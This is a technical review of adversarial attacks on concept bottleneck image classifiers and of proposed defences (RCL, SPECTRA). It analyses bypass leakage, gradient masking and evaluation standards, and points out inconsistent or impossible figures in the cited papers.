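A bypass makes the attack easier because the concept values don't have to change. Suppose the toy label head has a fifth input that the user never sees and that adds nothing to the score on an ordinary photograph. If a perturbation pushes that input's contribution to −1.2, the score falls from 1.15 to −0.05 and the label becomes B, even if the four concept values don't change.

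Hard concepts do not prevent this attack. They raise the toy score to 2.3, so the hidden input must contribute less than −2.3 to change the prediction, but the reported concepts still stay the same. Correcting the concepts by hand may not help either. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) studies interventions that hold the bypass value fixed while a user edits the concepts, so whatever an attacker had put there would remain.

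Opsahl and Antun proposed two models of this kind, both of which carry hidden features past the concept layer. CBM-Res adds these features to the signal from the concepts, and CBM-Skip places them alongside the concept values. The researchers did not attack either model. But when they replaced soft concepts with hard ones, the ordinary CBM lost a substantial part of its accuracy on birds, while the two bypass models lost very little. The bypass evidently supplies much of the information that the ordinary model gets from soft values, so the bypass models are probably at least as exposed.

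Results on CUB show why developers add a bypass. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the true annotations of each photograph and reached no more than 37.5% accuracy in identifying species. Published models commonly exceed 70%, so they must use information beyond those annotations.

The concept embedding model (CEM), a popular design, contains a bypass inside its concepts. It computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept's value. The label head receives the mixed vectors, but the user sees only the value. To measure how much the vectors add, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the visible values alone. It reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the CEM. The gap was wider when they trained on annotations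 of individual photographs instead of a majority vote for each species. The classifier then reached 52.2% and the CEM 67.5%.

They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, such as the wing for a wing colour. This changed the CEM's label in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's value fell by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Blurring is not an adversarial attack, and the average doesn't show how many concept lists stayed exactly the same. Still, if blurring can change the label with so little effect on the concept, an attacker who optimises for that outcome should achieve it more often.

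A developer can measure how much a model relies on its bypass with the Sidechannel Independence Score, which Debot and Marra (2025) propose in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. The score is the share of inputs whose label stays the same when the bypass is replaced with a value that does not depend on the input. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, in some cases even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without this replacement raised the score. For one linear model on photographs of faces, the penalty moved most of the weight onto the concepts and reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

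Debot and Marra compute their score on ordinary images, so a high score does not guarantee security. The toy bypass that normally contributes nothing would get a perfect score and still let an attacker change the prediction. Leakage measures can also miss a bypass entirely. Skirzyński and colleagues found a leakage of 0.0017 for an energy-based model, which scores how well labels and concepts fit together, and 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM. The energy-based model's leakage was so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

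### What hard concepts rule out

With hard concepts and no bypass, an attack can change the label only by changing at least one reported concept. The model predicts the label f(b(x)), where b(x) is the yes/no list for an image x. If b(x′) = b(x) for a perturbed image x′, then f must return the same label for both. In the toy model, values of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 become 1, 1, 0 and 1. The score is 2.3 before and after the attack, so the label stays A.

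This holds for any concept predictor, perturbation budget and level of attacker knowledge, but only if the user sees the complete list of concepts that f receives. An interface that shows only the ten most important of 112 concepts would let an attacker change the label through the other 102.

The literature disagrees on whether hard CBMs can have leakage, but this makes no difference to the attack described here, since any information that passes through a hard list of yes/no concept values appears on that list. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard CBMs have no leakage by definition. Saralajew and colleagues object that a hard list can still identify the species when every photograph of that species has the same annotations, as in the usual version of CUB. In one of their tests, adding the label loss to training lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, but raised the species accuracy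 of a linear classifier that saw only the yes/no values from 46.0% to 55.3%.

The attacker's remaining option is to change the list and hope that nobody notices. The user never sees the original list, so they can spot a changed entry only by comparing it with the image. Hard concepts can make the label easier to change. If a perturbation moves striped wing from 0.6 to 0.49 and white belly from 0.3 to 0.5, the hard list becomes yes, no, yes, yes, and the model predicts B. This perturbation moves the concept scores a distance of about 0.23, roughly half of what the soft model requires, because thresholding turns a small shift across 0.5 into a full change between 0 and 1. For a bird whose only reported concept is a curved beak, the hard score is 0.8, and flipping that one entry is enough to change the label.

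Checking entries against the image is also difficult. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level annotations used to train most CUB models agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. About 20 entries per bird are therefore disputed even without an attack, and one or two more would be easy to overlook.

### The price in accuracy

Opsahl and Antun show the accuracy cost of hard concepts only in graphs. Saralajew and colleagues give figures for a joint CBM on CUB, where they trained linear classifiers on its soft and hard concept values:

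| Annotations used in training | Model's own label head | Classifier on soft values | Classifier on hard values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote for each species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Individual photographs | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

Thresholding alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with species-level annotations and 5.1 points with individual ones. Replacing the model's own label head with the classifier on hard values would lower it more, by 4.2 and 6.1 points, though part of that loss may come from fitting the classifier after the rest of the model. Another of their models had a concept predictor trained only on the species-level annotations, without the label loss. Its accuracy was 72.1% on soft values and 72.6% on hard ones. On the usual version of CUB, a developer who trains the concept predictor separately may therefore be able to use hard concepts with little loss of accuracy.

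If thresholding the concepts greatly reduces accuracy, the label depends on detail that the user can't see. Keeping the soft values can be unsafe even when thresholding barely reduces accuracy. The toy model gives the original photograph the same label with soft and hard concepts, yet the attack still works on the soft version.

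## Robustness compared with standard networks

Nobody has yet shown that a concept layer makes the label harder or easier to attack than in an ordinary network. In the only direct comparison that used pixel attacks, CBMs did better than ordinary networks at some attack strengths and worse at others. The comparison also lacks the tests needed to distinguish a robust model from one that only appears robust because the attack works poorly on it.

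Opsahl and Antun's attack on bird photographs showed that CBMs are not safe, but whether a standard network would have done better or worse is an open question.

### The comparison on birds and digits

*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on a joint CBM, a sequential CBM and an ordinary network, using projected gradient descent with full access to the weights. For CUB, all three models used Inception V3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, with its output resized to 112 numbers and a linear label head on top. For ConceptMNIST, all three used a small network with two convolutional layers.

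| Images | Training | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Normal | None | Ordinary network ahead |
| CUB | Normal | 0.0005 to 0.001 | Ordinary network ahead |
| CUB | Normal | 0.005 | Sequential CBM ahead of the ordinary network by 10.7 points and of the joint CBM by 9.0 |
| ConceptMNIST | Normal | None | Nearly equal, sequential CBM slightly ahead |
| ConceptMNIST | Normal | Above 0.1 | Sequential CBM ahead of the ordinary network by 3.7 points and of the joint CBM by 2.2 |
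| CUB | On attacked images | Several | Ordinary network ahead by about 9 points |
| ConceptMNIST | On attacked images | Several | Ordinary network slightly ahead |

With the margins subtracted, the joint CBM is only 1.7 points above the ordinary network on birds and 1.5 on digits. Any benefit therefore comes from sequential training rather than from concept layers in general.

The perturbation budgets used on bird images are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is just over one brightness level out of 256. The common limit of 0.03 is six times larger. A 10.7-point lead at 0.005 would matter much less if all three models failed completely at 0.03.

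The last two rows show results after adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked images to the training set. On birds, this reversed the ranking and made the ordinary network the more robust model, including against attack budgets not used in training. Rasheed and colleagues then tested the adversarially trained models with two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which both look for the smallest change that alters the label. The ordinary network was again more robust on birds, while the digit results were mixed.

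According to the abstract, CBMs maintain higher accuracy than traditional models and defend better against a range of attacks. The bird results are hard to reconcile with this claim, because the standard network did better on clean images, under the weakest attacks, and in every test after adversarial training.

In a further test on digits, Rasheed and colleagues added concepts such as closed loops and intersecting lines. The ordinary network always had the lowest accuracy on attacked images, but the joint CBM's accuracy rose and fell erratically as the number of concepts grew. Rasheed and colleagues suggest this is because some concepts are more robust than others. Since they describe no repeated training runs, chance could also explain the changes.

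### Does the bottleneck filter out the attack?

Rasheed and colleagues attribute their results to compression. They argue that the concept layer keeps what matters for the label and discards the fine detail that an attacker exploits. Their experiment can't support this explanation, because the ordinary network has the same 112-number layer as the CBMs and so compresses the image just as much. The models differ only in whether training ties those numbers to concept annotations.

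They also offer a proof, in which they measure vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels and use the chain rule to split it into a part from f and a part from g. They argue that both parts should be small because g discards irrelevant variation. But the ordinary network is also a composition f(g(x)), and the chain rule splits its gradient in the same way. Nothing in the derivation makes the CBM's product smaller, so the proof assumes its conclusion.

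A second derivation measures the information that the concepts filter out as

ΔI = H(y | x, c) − H(y | x)

where H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The model computes c from x, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more from c. The two terms are equal and ΔI is zero for every CBM. Sinha and Zhang nevertheless suggest in their survey that this reduction in uncertainty can serve as a proxy for how exposed a CBM is.

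There is some evidence that other kinds of bottleneck improve robustness. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) is a training method that limits how much information a network's internal representation carries. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports that networks trained this way outperformed an adversarially trained network on small colour photographs, even against the attack used to train that network. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) found that networks with variational bottlenecks lost considerably less accuracy under attack than ordinary ones.

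I would not carry these results over to CBMs, and neither work tested named concepts.

Both methods limit information directly, but a concept layer limits only the number of values that pass through it. Work on leakage shows that each soft value can still carry fine detail about the image.

### Extra targets and inherited errors

A better argument for CBMs is that a network trained on concept annotations must predict features such as beak shape and wing colour, so it has less freedom to rely on faint patterns that happen to correlate with a species. Mao and colleagues made a similar claim in 2020 about multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, but Ghamizi and colleagues disputed it in 2022.

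Even if multi-task learning improves robustness, the benefit may not transfer to concept bottleneck models. Extra tasks clearly hinder an attacker who has to fool all the outputs together, because a change that helps with one may hurt another. An attacker on a concept bottleneck model only needs a wrong label, whichever concepts change. The concept annotations also constrain only what the concept predictor g outputs on the training images, not which features it uses. Like a standard network, g can learn to detect a striped wing from faint patterns, and the erasure attacks of Sinha and colleagues show how easily concept predictions change.

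The case against CBMs is that g is an unprotected deep network and f inherits its errors. In the toy model, the absolute values of the four weights add up to 5, so an attacker who shifts every concept value by only 0.23 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 1.15, which is enough to reach the boundary between A and B. With 112 concepts and weights of similar size, the shift per concept could be far smaller.

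Redundancy offers some protection if two species differ in many concepts, since a few random errors would not turn one species' list of concepts into the other's. But an attacker can design one perturbation that pushes many concepts towards the same wrong species.

Sinha and Zhang assert that the sparseness of the concept space makes attacks on it even more effective, while Rasheed and colleagues argue that compressing the image into concepts leaves less to attack. Neither claim establishes what happens to the label when an attacker can change only pixels.

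### Comparisons on generated images

Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a post-hoc CBM that used the same backbone. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a network that is already trained. As in their random tests, they altered an image generator's inputs or concepts rather than pixels, but here they chose the changes with APGD-CE, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically.

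Both models score 100% before the attack by construction, because Zhang and colleagues kept only images on which the two agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. Accuracy under attack on generated birds was:

| What the attacker changes | Budget | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's input | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Generator's input | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
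| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM does better in the first two rows and worse in the others. These budgets do not limit pixel changes, and a changed input can produce a visibly different bird, whose correct label might be different. Zhang and colleagues accept that their tests do not replace attacks on pixels.

The CBM resisted the gradient attack better than the ResNet-50 but was slightly less stable under random changes to the generator's input. At a noise level of 0.05, the label changed for 31.4% of images with the CBM and 27.1% with the ResNet-50. The CBM was less stable at all five noise levels, though none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The CBM may have safer decision boundaries in the worst-case direction, or its gradients may be a less reliable guide to changes that would flip the label.

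Zhang and colleagues also report a measure that misleading gradients cannot inflate. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most frequent label. If that label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has p₂, the smoothed label cannot change within a distance of

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ at 0.10, the smoothed ResNet-50 kept the reference label on 81.7% of images with an average R of 0.103, against 77.2% and 0.092 for the CBM. This favours the ordinary network, but it describes the smoothed models rather than the originals.

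The choice of backbone can also reverse which model is more robust. On RIVAL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals to which Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes, noise of 0.3 changed 8.0% of the standard ResNet-50's labels and 6.1% of its CBM's. With DenseNet-161, the same noise changed 6.7% of the standard network's labels and 10.0% of its CBM's.

### How a concept layer can fake robustness

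A gradient-based attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient does not lead to it. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a vulnerable model look robust.

The sigmoid can shrink a concept's influence on the gradient of the score. If z is a concept's logit and v its value, a small change in z changes v by v(1 − v) times as much. The concept's influence on the gradient is therefore its weight times v(1 − v), times the effect of the pixels on z. In the toy model, curved beak has a weight of 2, so at a value of 0.9 the first two factors give 0.18. At a logit of 8, the value is 0.9997 and the product is about 0.0007.

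Saturated concepts distort projected gradient descent because their gradients shrink far more than those of other concepts. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so shrinking the whole gradient evenly would not affect it. When the shrinkage is uneven, the unsaturated concepts largely determine the perturbation, and a saturated concept such as "curved beak" has almost no influence, even if a small perturbation could reverse it. In 32-bit arithmetic, a concept value with a logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1 and its gradient becomes zero.

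Changing the gradient does not by itself make a concept harder to flip. If a developer multiplies all of g's logits by ten, each logit keeps its sign, so every image keeps its reported concepts. The same perturbations flip an entry as before, even though the gradient has changed. Hard concepts are the extreme case because thresholding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a naive gradient attack on the label would never change a pixel.

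Rasheed and colleagues define vulnerability as the size of the gradient, so by their measure this masking would count as robustness. It is unclear whether it affected their experiments. They mention no sigmoid between the two parts, and if the label head received raw logits, as in Koh and colleagues' bird models, this cause is absent. But they don't report the number of steps or the step size, and an attack with few steps can fail for other reasons.

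Masking could also explain the reversal after adversarial training. If the attack produces weak examples for the CBM, the CBM learns little from training on them. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) suggests another explanation. It found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 30 neurons that detect colours and one that detects dogs, while the normally trained version had 2 and 15. Adversarial training may therefore hinder the learning of high-level concepts. However, many of the CUB concepts are colours, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation on a CBM.

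### Checking for a false gain

The most direct check is to leave the sigmoid out of the attack. The attacker uses the label head's weights to push the concept logits directly, lowering those for curved beak, striped wing and long tail and raising the one for white belly. The attack counts as a success only if the complete model changes its label. For hard concepts, the attacker can keep the threshold when running the model but replace it with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

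A transfer attack computes perturbations on the standard network and applies them to the CBM, so it needs no gradient from the CBM. If these perturbations do more damage than an attack computed on the CBM itself, the direct attack was too weak. A failed transfer is only weak evidence that the CBM is robust, because the two models may have different weaknesses.

Gradient-free attacks try changes to an input and keep those that bring the model's scores closer to an error. *CLIPure* (2025) tests a defence for CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, using the gradient-free Square Attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The attack cut one version's accuracy to 3.32% on a ten-class set, which is worse than guessing. Another version withstood the Square Attack, but the defence remained vulnerable to attacks with full access to the model. Gradient-free attacks are therefore worth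 running, but passing them is not enough to show that a defence is robust.

Finally, the tester can raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With a budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so the model must give them all the same label. Accuracy on 200 equally common species then cannot exceed 0.5%. If accuracy levels off well above that as the budget grows, the attack has failed.

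### What a fair comparison needs

The CBM and the ordinary network should share a backbone, pretraining and image size. A third network should have a layer as narrow as the concept layer but no concept annotations, to separate the effect of width from that of supervision. Testers should attack each model on the same correctly classified images, repeat the training several times, and also report clean accuracy. For each image, they should count the result of the most successful attack among those above, testing several budgets, including one of 8 brightness levels.

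No published comparison seems to meet these requirements. Rasheed and colleagues come closest. They match the architectures and attack pixels, but they report no transfer or gradient-free attacks, and their standard network already contains the narrow layer. Zhang and colleagues match the backbones but do not attack pixels. Sridhar includes no standard network for comparison, and such a network would have no equivalent of his distances in concept space.

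No published study appears to compare CBMs built on CLIP with ordinary networks under pixel attacks. The same appears to be true of label-free CBMs, whose concept labels come from pretrained models instead of people.

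## Training concept bottleneck models to resist perturbed inputs

A developer can make a CBM more resistant to perturbed images by strengthening either of its two parts. A steadier concept predictor g reduces how much small pixel changes move the concept values, and a wider margin in the label head f keeps the label the same under larger changes in those values. In the toy model, a steadier g would keep striped wing near 0.6 when an attacker tries to lower it to 0.4. A wider margin would not protect the striped wing value, but it would make it harder to change the label from A to B.

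Sinha and colleagues work on g with Robust Concept Learning (RCL), and Sridhar works on f with SPECTRA. Both report large gains. The gains from RCL are probably partly real, but they were measured against weak attacks, and the method considerably reduces accuracy on birds. The main figure reported for SPECTRA cannot be the distance it is described as.

### Robust Concept Learning

RCL is a form of adversarial training, which means that the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly on the attacked images. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

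1. Make a copy x̃ of each image x.
2. Compute the concept loss on the copy, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel of x̃ by one small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the model's weights to reduce the total loss, L = u · (label loss) + λ · (concept loss) + (adversarial loss).

The label and concept losses are computed on the original image, and the adversarial loss is computed on the perturbed copy. The weight u is either 0 or 1, depending on the stage of training.

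Suppose the toy bird's true annotations are yes, yes, no and yes. Its concept values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, so the concept loss (the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the correct answers) is about 1.20. The gradient of this loss with respect to each concept's logit is the value minus the annotation, with yes as 1 and no as 0, which gives −0.1 for curved beak, −0.4 for striped wing, 0.3 for white belly and −0.2 for long tail. The inner loop therefore pushes hardest on striped wing and white belly, the two concepts with values closest to 0.5, unless the pixels have much more influence on the others.

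This attack is cruder than erasure because it raises the error on all concepts together and ignores the label. Sinha and colleagues describe it as simulating a weak attacker. They use it because photographs of, say, black-winged birds cover only some combinations of size and shape, and an attacker can exploit the gaps. The perturbed copies are meant to fill those gaps.

The strength of the inner loop largely determines what the model learns to resist, but Sinha and colleagues don't give its step size or number of steps. They write that x̃ must stay within a budget, but the pseudocode doesn't enforce one.

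### The two-stage schedule

RCL can be used with ordinary joint training, but Sinha and colleagues recommend their hybrid schedule. For the first half of the epochs, it trains only g, with the label head frozen, u set to 0 and λ set to 1. In the second half, it sets u to 1 and trains g and the label head together at a lower learning rate (0.005 instead of 0.01 for birds). The aim is to combine the steadier concept predictions of sequential training with the better label predictions of joint training.

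Sinha and colleagues never combined RCL with sequential training, so their experiments do not establish their claim that this schedule clearly outperforms both sequential and joint training. A sequential version of RCL would be worth trying, since g would learn from perturbed images and the label loss could not then undo what g had learned.

### Which loss did they use?

The equation and the pseudocode for RCL define the adversarial loss differently. The equation uses the concept loss on the perturbed copy x̃, which trains g to predict the right concepts for x̃. The pseudocode uses the label loss on x̃, which trains the model to predict the right species regardless of which concepts it predicts.

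The second version could easily backfire. An attacker who wants to falsify the explanation has to change the concepts without changing the label, and training a model to keep its label when its concepts are wrong makes that easier. The second version would also make little sense in the first half of training, when g would be trained to fit a frozen, untrained label head. The measured attacks became much less successful, so the experiments probably followed the equation. Sinha and colleagues say they released code for ConceptMNIST, which may show which version they used for that dataset.

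The stated weight of the adversarial loss is 1 on every dataset, but the ordinary concept loss has a weight of only 0.001 on birds during joint training. If these weights are right and training follows the equation, RCL both shows the model perturbed images and penalizes concept errors about a thousand times more heavily. Some of the benefit on birds could come from the heavier penalty alone. The experiments lack a control for this, which would be a joint model trained with a concept weight of 1 and no perturbed images.

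### Results against the original attacks

Sinha and colleagues ran the same erasure and confounding attacks on the models trained with RCL:

| Attack | Dataset | Joint | Hybrid | Joint with RCL | Hybrid with RCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, success | ConceptMNIST | 67% | 51% | 22% | 18% |
| Erasure, success | CUB | 66% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Erasure, success | OAI | 62% | 54% | 5% | 1% |
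| Confounding, Jaccard index | ConceptMNIST | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Confounding, Jaccard index | CUB | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Confounding, average change | OAI | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.0058 | 0.0019 |

The largest reductions, from 66% to 23% on birds and from 62% to 1% on knees, compare a joint model with a hybrid one. When the training schedule is the same, erasure on birds falls from 66% to 32% for joint training and from 59% to 23% for hybrid training. Both drops are still large and well outside the variation between the three training runs.

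Confounding remains a serious problem on bird images. A Jaccard index of 0.54 means that only about half of the concepts on either list appear on both. For the hybrid model with RCL, 61% of the original concepts remain after the attack, compared with 31% for the undefended joint model, so an attacker can still remove about two in five without changing the predicted species.

In the knee results, the average change in a concept value is about 370 times smaller with RCL than without it under the same hybrid schedule. (Sinha and colleagues compare 0.0019 with 0.35, but 0.35 is the smallest change for the sequential model, not an average.) A reduction this large is somewhat suspicious. Either g hardly responds any more to pixel changes in the directions that the attack tries, or the attack has stopped working for some other reason.

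The results for the introduction attack on birds are unreliable. In their main results for the hybrid model with RCL, Sinha and colleagues report that the attack adds new concepts equal to 23% of the original number and leaves 97% of the original ones in place. They give the same 23% in the version published at AAAI. But in the appendix, which tests several budgets, they report that the attack adds 7% and leaves 61% in place at the same budget of 0.2.

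Both figures look like copying errors. The pair 7% and 61% also appears in the confounding results for the same model and budget, and 23 ± 2% is exactly that model's erasure result. The appendix reports 12% and 14% at the larger budgets of 0.4 and 0.5, so the true figure at 0.2 is probably below 12%. The joint model with RCL, where introduction fell from 33% to 13%, has no conflicting figure. The digit results have a smaller mismatch: the hybrid model's erasure rate at a budget of 30 is 18% in the main results and 22% in the appendix.

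### The price in accuracy

RCL makes the bird model worse at its ordinary job. These are the errors on unperturbed images, with the knee columns giving root-mean-square errors instead of shares:

| Model | CUB: label | CUB: concepts | OAI: label | OAI: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Joint | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
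| Joint with RCL | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Hybrid with RCL | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

On birds, the label error rises from 0.19 for the joint model to 0.28 for the hybrid model with RCL, and the concept error rises from 0.13 to 0.18. With 112 concepts, a concept error of 0.18 means about 20 wrong concepts per ordinary photograph. The undefended sequential model gets about 8 wrong and also identifies the species more accurately. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without RCL as similar, which is true only of the digits, where the label error rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the concept error stays at 0.03.

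On the bird data, RCL is a poor choice for someone who reads the concept list, unless attacks are common. It gives every user a dozen more false entries than the sequential model would, to protect against an attack that most photographs will never undergo. RCL looks more attractive on the knee data because these attacks falsify the concepts, and its concept predictions improve slightly (from 0.58 to 0.53), although its label predictions get worse (from 0.38 to 0.45).

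The loss of accuracy also affects the attack results. Sinha and colleagues skip the images that a model handles badly, so a less accurate model is tested on a different and probably easier set of images. Testing each pair of models only on the images that both handle correctly would remove this advantage.

### No attack designed for RCL

Sinha and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, which are attacks that a tester designs around a defence using full knowledge of how it works. They tested the defended models with the same attacks they used on the undefended ones, with the same losses and the same loop that stops when a single pixel reaches the limit.

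They did vary the budget, and the results give some reason for suspicion:

| Dataset | Budgets | Joint | Hybrid with RCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptMNIST | 10, 30, 50 | 53%, 67%, 70% | 18%, 22%, 24% |
| CUB | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 65%, 99%, 99% | 23%, 31%, 36% |
| OAI | 10, 15, 20 | 62%, 71%, 74% | 1%, 1%, 1% |

A perturbation budget of 0.5 is enough to turn a black wing mid-grey. An accurate model should then no longer predict a black wing, and for many birds the other concepts should still be enough to identify the species. Yet the attack succeeds 36% of the time. The more likely explanation is that it misses perturbations that exist, either because of gradient masking or because it stops too early.

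A better test would use the concept's logit in the attack loss instead of its 0-to-1 value. It would also project pixels back to the limit and continue, start from several random points, and include perturbations computed on an undefended model. For erasure, the tester could stop lowering a concept's value once it is safely below 0.5 and spend the remaining steps on restoring the label. These changes need no new theory, and the digit model is small enough that running them would take little compute.

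Adversarial training has held up better than most defences for ordinary networks, so RCL probably makes concepts harder to change, though it is unclear by how much. Sinha and colleagues also don't report how often an ordinary label attack succeeds against the defended models. A more stable g should also help against label attacks, because an attacker who perturbs the pixels can affect f only through g.

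### The shortest move that changes the label

SPECTRA starts from a correct and useful formula. Suppose the label head is linear. For each class it multiplies the concept values c by that class's weights and adds a constant, so the score for class y is w_y · c + b_y. The gap between the predicted class y and another class t is

m = (w_y − w_t) · c + (b_y − b_t)

A move δ in the concept values changes this gap by (w_y − w_t) · δ. For a move of a given length, the gap shrinks fastest when δ points directly against the weight difference, and each unit of length then removes ‖w_y − w_t‖ from the gap, where the bars denote length. The shortest move that closes the gap is therefore

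d = m / ‖w_y − w_t‖

With more than two classes, the nearest boundary is the one that matters, so the attacker takes the smallest d over all t.

The toy model has only one score, so its four weights serve as the weight difference. The length of this weight vector is √(4 + 1 + 2.25 + 0.25) = 2.74, and d is 1.15 / 2.74 = 0.42. The move changes each concept in proportion to its weight. Curved beak falls from 0.9 to 0.59, striped wing from 0.6 to 0.45 and long tail from 0.8 to 0.72, while white belly rises from 0.3 to 0.53. A slightly longer move in the same direction makes the model predict class B.

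Sridhar calls 1/d the attackability score. His training method adds a penalty that rewards large values of d:

stability loss = −log(1 + d²)

For the toy bird this is −0.16, and it becomes more negative as d grows. The total loss is the concept loss plus the label loss plus λₛ times the stability loss. The weight λₛ increases gradually over the first five epochs so that the stability loss does not dominate the total loss before the model has learned the concepts.

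The penalty acts only on f. In the pseudocode, d depends on the annotated concepts and the label head's weights, not on the values that g predicts, so its gradient never reaches g. Joint training may still change g indirectly through the label loss. But the penalty does not train g to keep its concept values steady when the pixels change, and SPECTRA was not designed to stop an attacker from falsifying the reported list.

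Squaring d also discards its sign. If the toy bird belongs to class B, the model is wrong by 1.15 points, but the magnitude of d is still 0.42. The penalty then pushes the model even further from the right answer. The label loss pushes the other way, but the penalty by itself does not distinguish a secure prediction from a confident mistake.

### Can the distance rise from 0.46 to over 4,200?

In the abstract, Sridhar writes that SPECTRA raises the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. His results for a ResNet-18 model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species show that these two claims belong to different models:

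| λₛ | Relative perturbation norm | Attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.736 | 77.3% |
| 0.075 | 0.84 | 1.189 | 73.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.092 | 236.07 | 0.004 | 60.2% |
| 0.100 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
| 0.300 | 49,129,937 | 0.000 | 54.9% |
| 1.000 | 36,764,692 | 0.000 | 46.0% |

The model with a norm of 4,249.58 has an accuracy of 61.6%, more than ten points below the baseline. Sridhar recommends λₛ = 0.083, where accuracy is only two points below the baseline but the norm is 14.30. Even that two-point drop is uncertain, because a penalty of 0.004 apparently raised accuracy by five points. This suggests that single training runs vary by at least that much, and he doesn't report repeated runs. The baseline is also weak compared with Koh and colleagues' CBMs, which identified 76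 to 80% of birds correctly with 200 species to choose from.

A norm of 4,249.58 can't be a distance between two sets of concept values. Each of the 312 values lies between 0 and 1, so two sets can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. The boundary also can't lie thousands of units away in a model that still tells species apart. If the model predicts each of two species at least sometimes, each scores higher than the other somewhere in the permitted range. The boundary between them must therefore pass through that range, so no bird can be more than 17.7 from it.

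Averaging cannot produce norms of 236, 4,249 and 49 million if d is what Sridhar defines it to be. Wherever the table has enough digits to check, the norm is one divided by the attackability score. This makes it a harmonic mean of d, which small distances affect most. The model classifies 61.6% of the birds correctly, so at least that share belong to species that it sometimes predicts. Each of those birds has a d of at most 17.7, so the harmonic mean cannot exceed about 29.

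The distance of 14.30 at the recommended setting is possible but hard to believe. A distance that long would require 204 concepts to change completely, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so two species would have to differ on about two thirds of the list. But many of CUB's attributes are alternative colours and shapes for the same body part, and any one bird lacks most of them.

### What the number measures instead

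Making the label head ignore the concepts can produce a huge d. If we divide the four weights in the toy model by 100 and change the constant from −1.2 to +1, the score becomes 1.02, the length of the weights becomes 0.027, and d rises to about 37, even though two lists of four values between 0 and 1 can be at most 2 apart. No list of concept values can now reach the boundary, so the model predicts A for every bird.

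With 15 species, training can do the same to some pairs of species by making their weights nearly equal and leaving their constants different. The stability loss has no lower limit, so with a strong enough penalty, this lowers the total loss no matter how much accuracy the model loses. With λₛ = 0.3, a distance of 49 million lowers the total loss by about 10.6, while guessing evenly among 15 species raises the label loss only to about 2.7. A loss with no lower limit has no minimum, which contradicts Sridhar's claim that training the label head on fixed concepts is sure to converge.

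This could also explain the sudden jump in the norm around λₛ = 0.083, which Sridhar calls a phase transition from a vulnerable model to a robust one. The jump may simply occur where reducing the weight differences starts to lower the total loss more than classifying birds correctly does. He also reports that a "sparsity loss", which he doesn't define, fell from 0.9457 without the penalty to 0.0084 at λₛ = 1. He takes this as a sign that only essential concepts remain active, but shrinking weights might produce the same fall.

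The attack's pseudocode may explain the remaining contradiction with the limit of 29. By default, the attack returns a move that puts the target species just ahead and leaves the other 14 species exactly tied behind it, rather than the shortest move that changes the label. Changing the label doesn't require this tie, and the concept values that produce it may lie far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the species' weights become similar, reaching the tie can require an enormous move. If the experiments used this default, the norm measures how far the attacker would have to move to reach this unnecessary tie.

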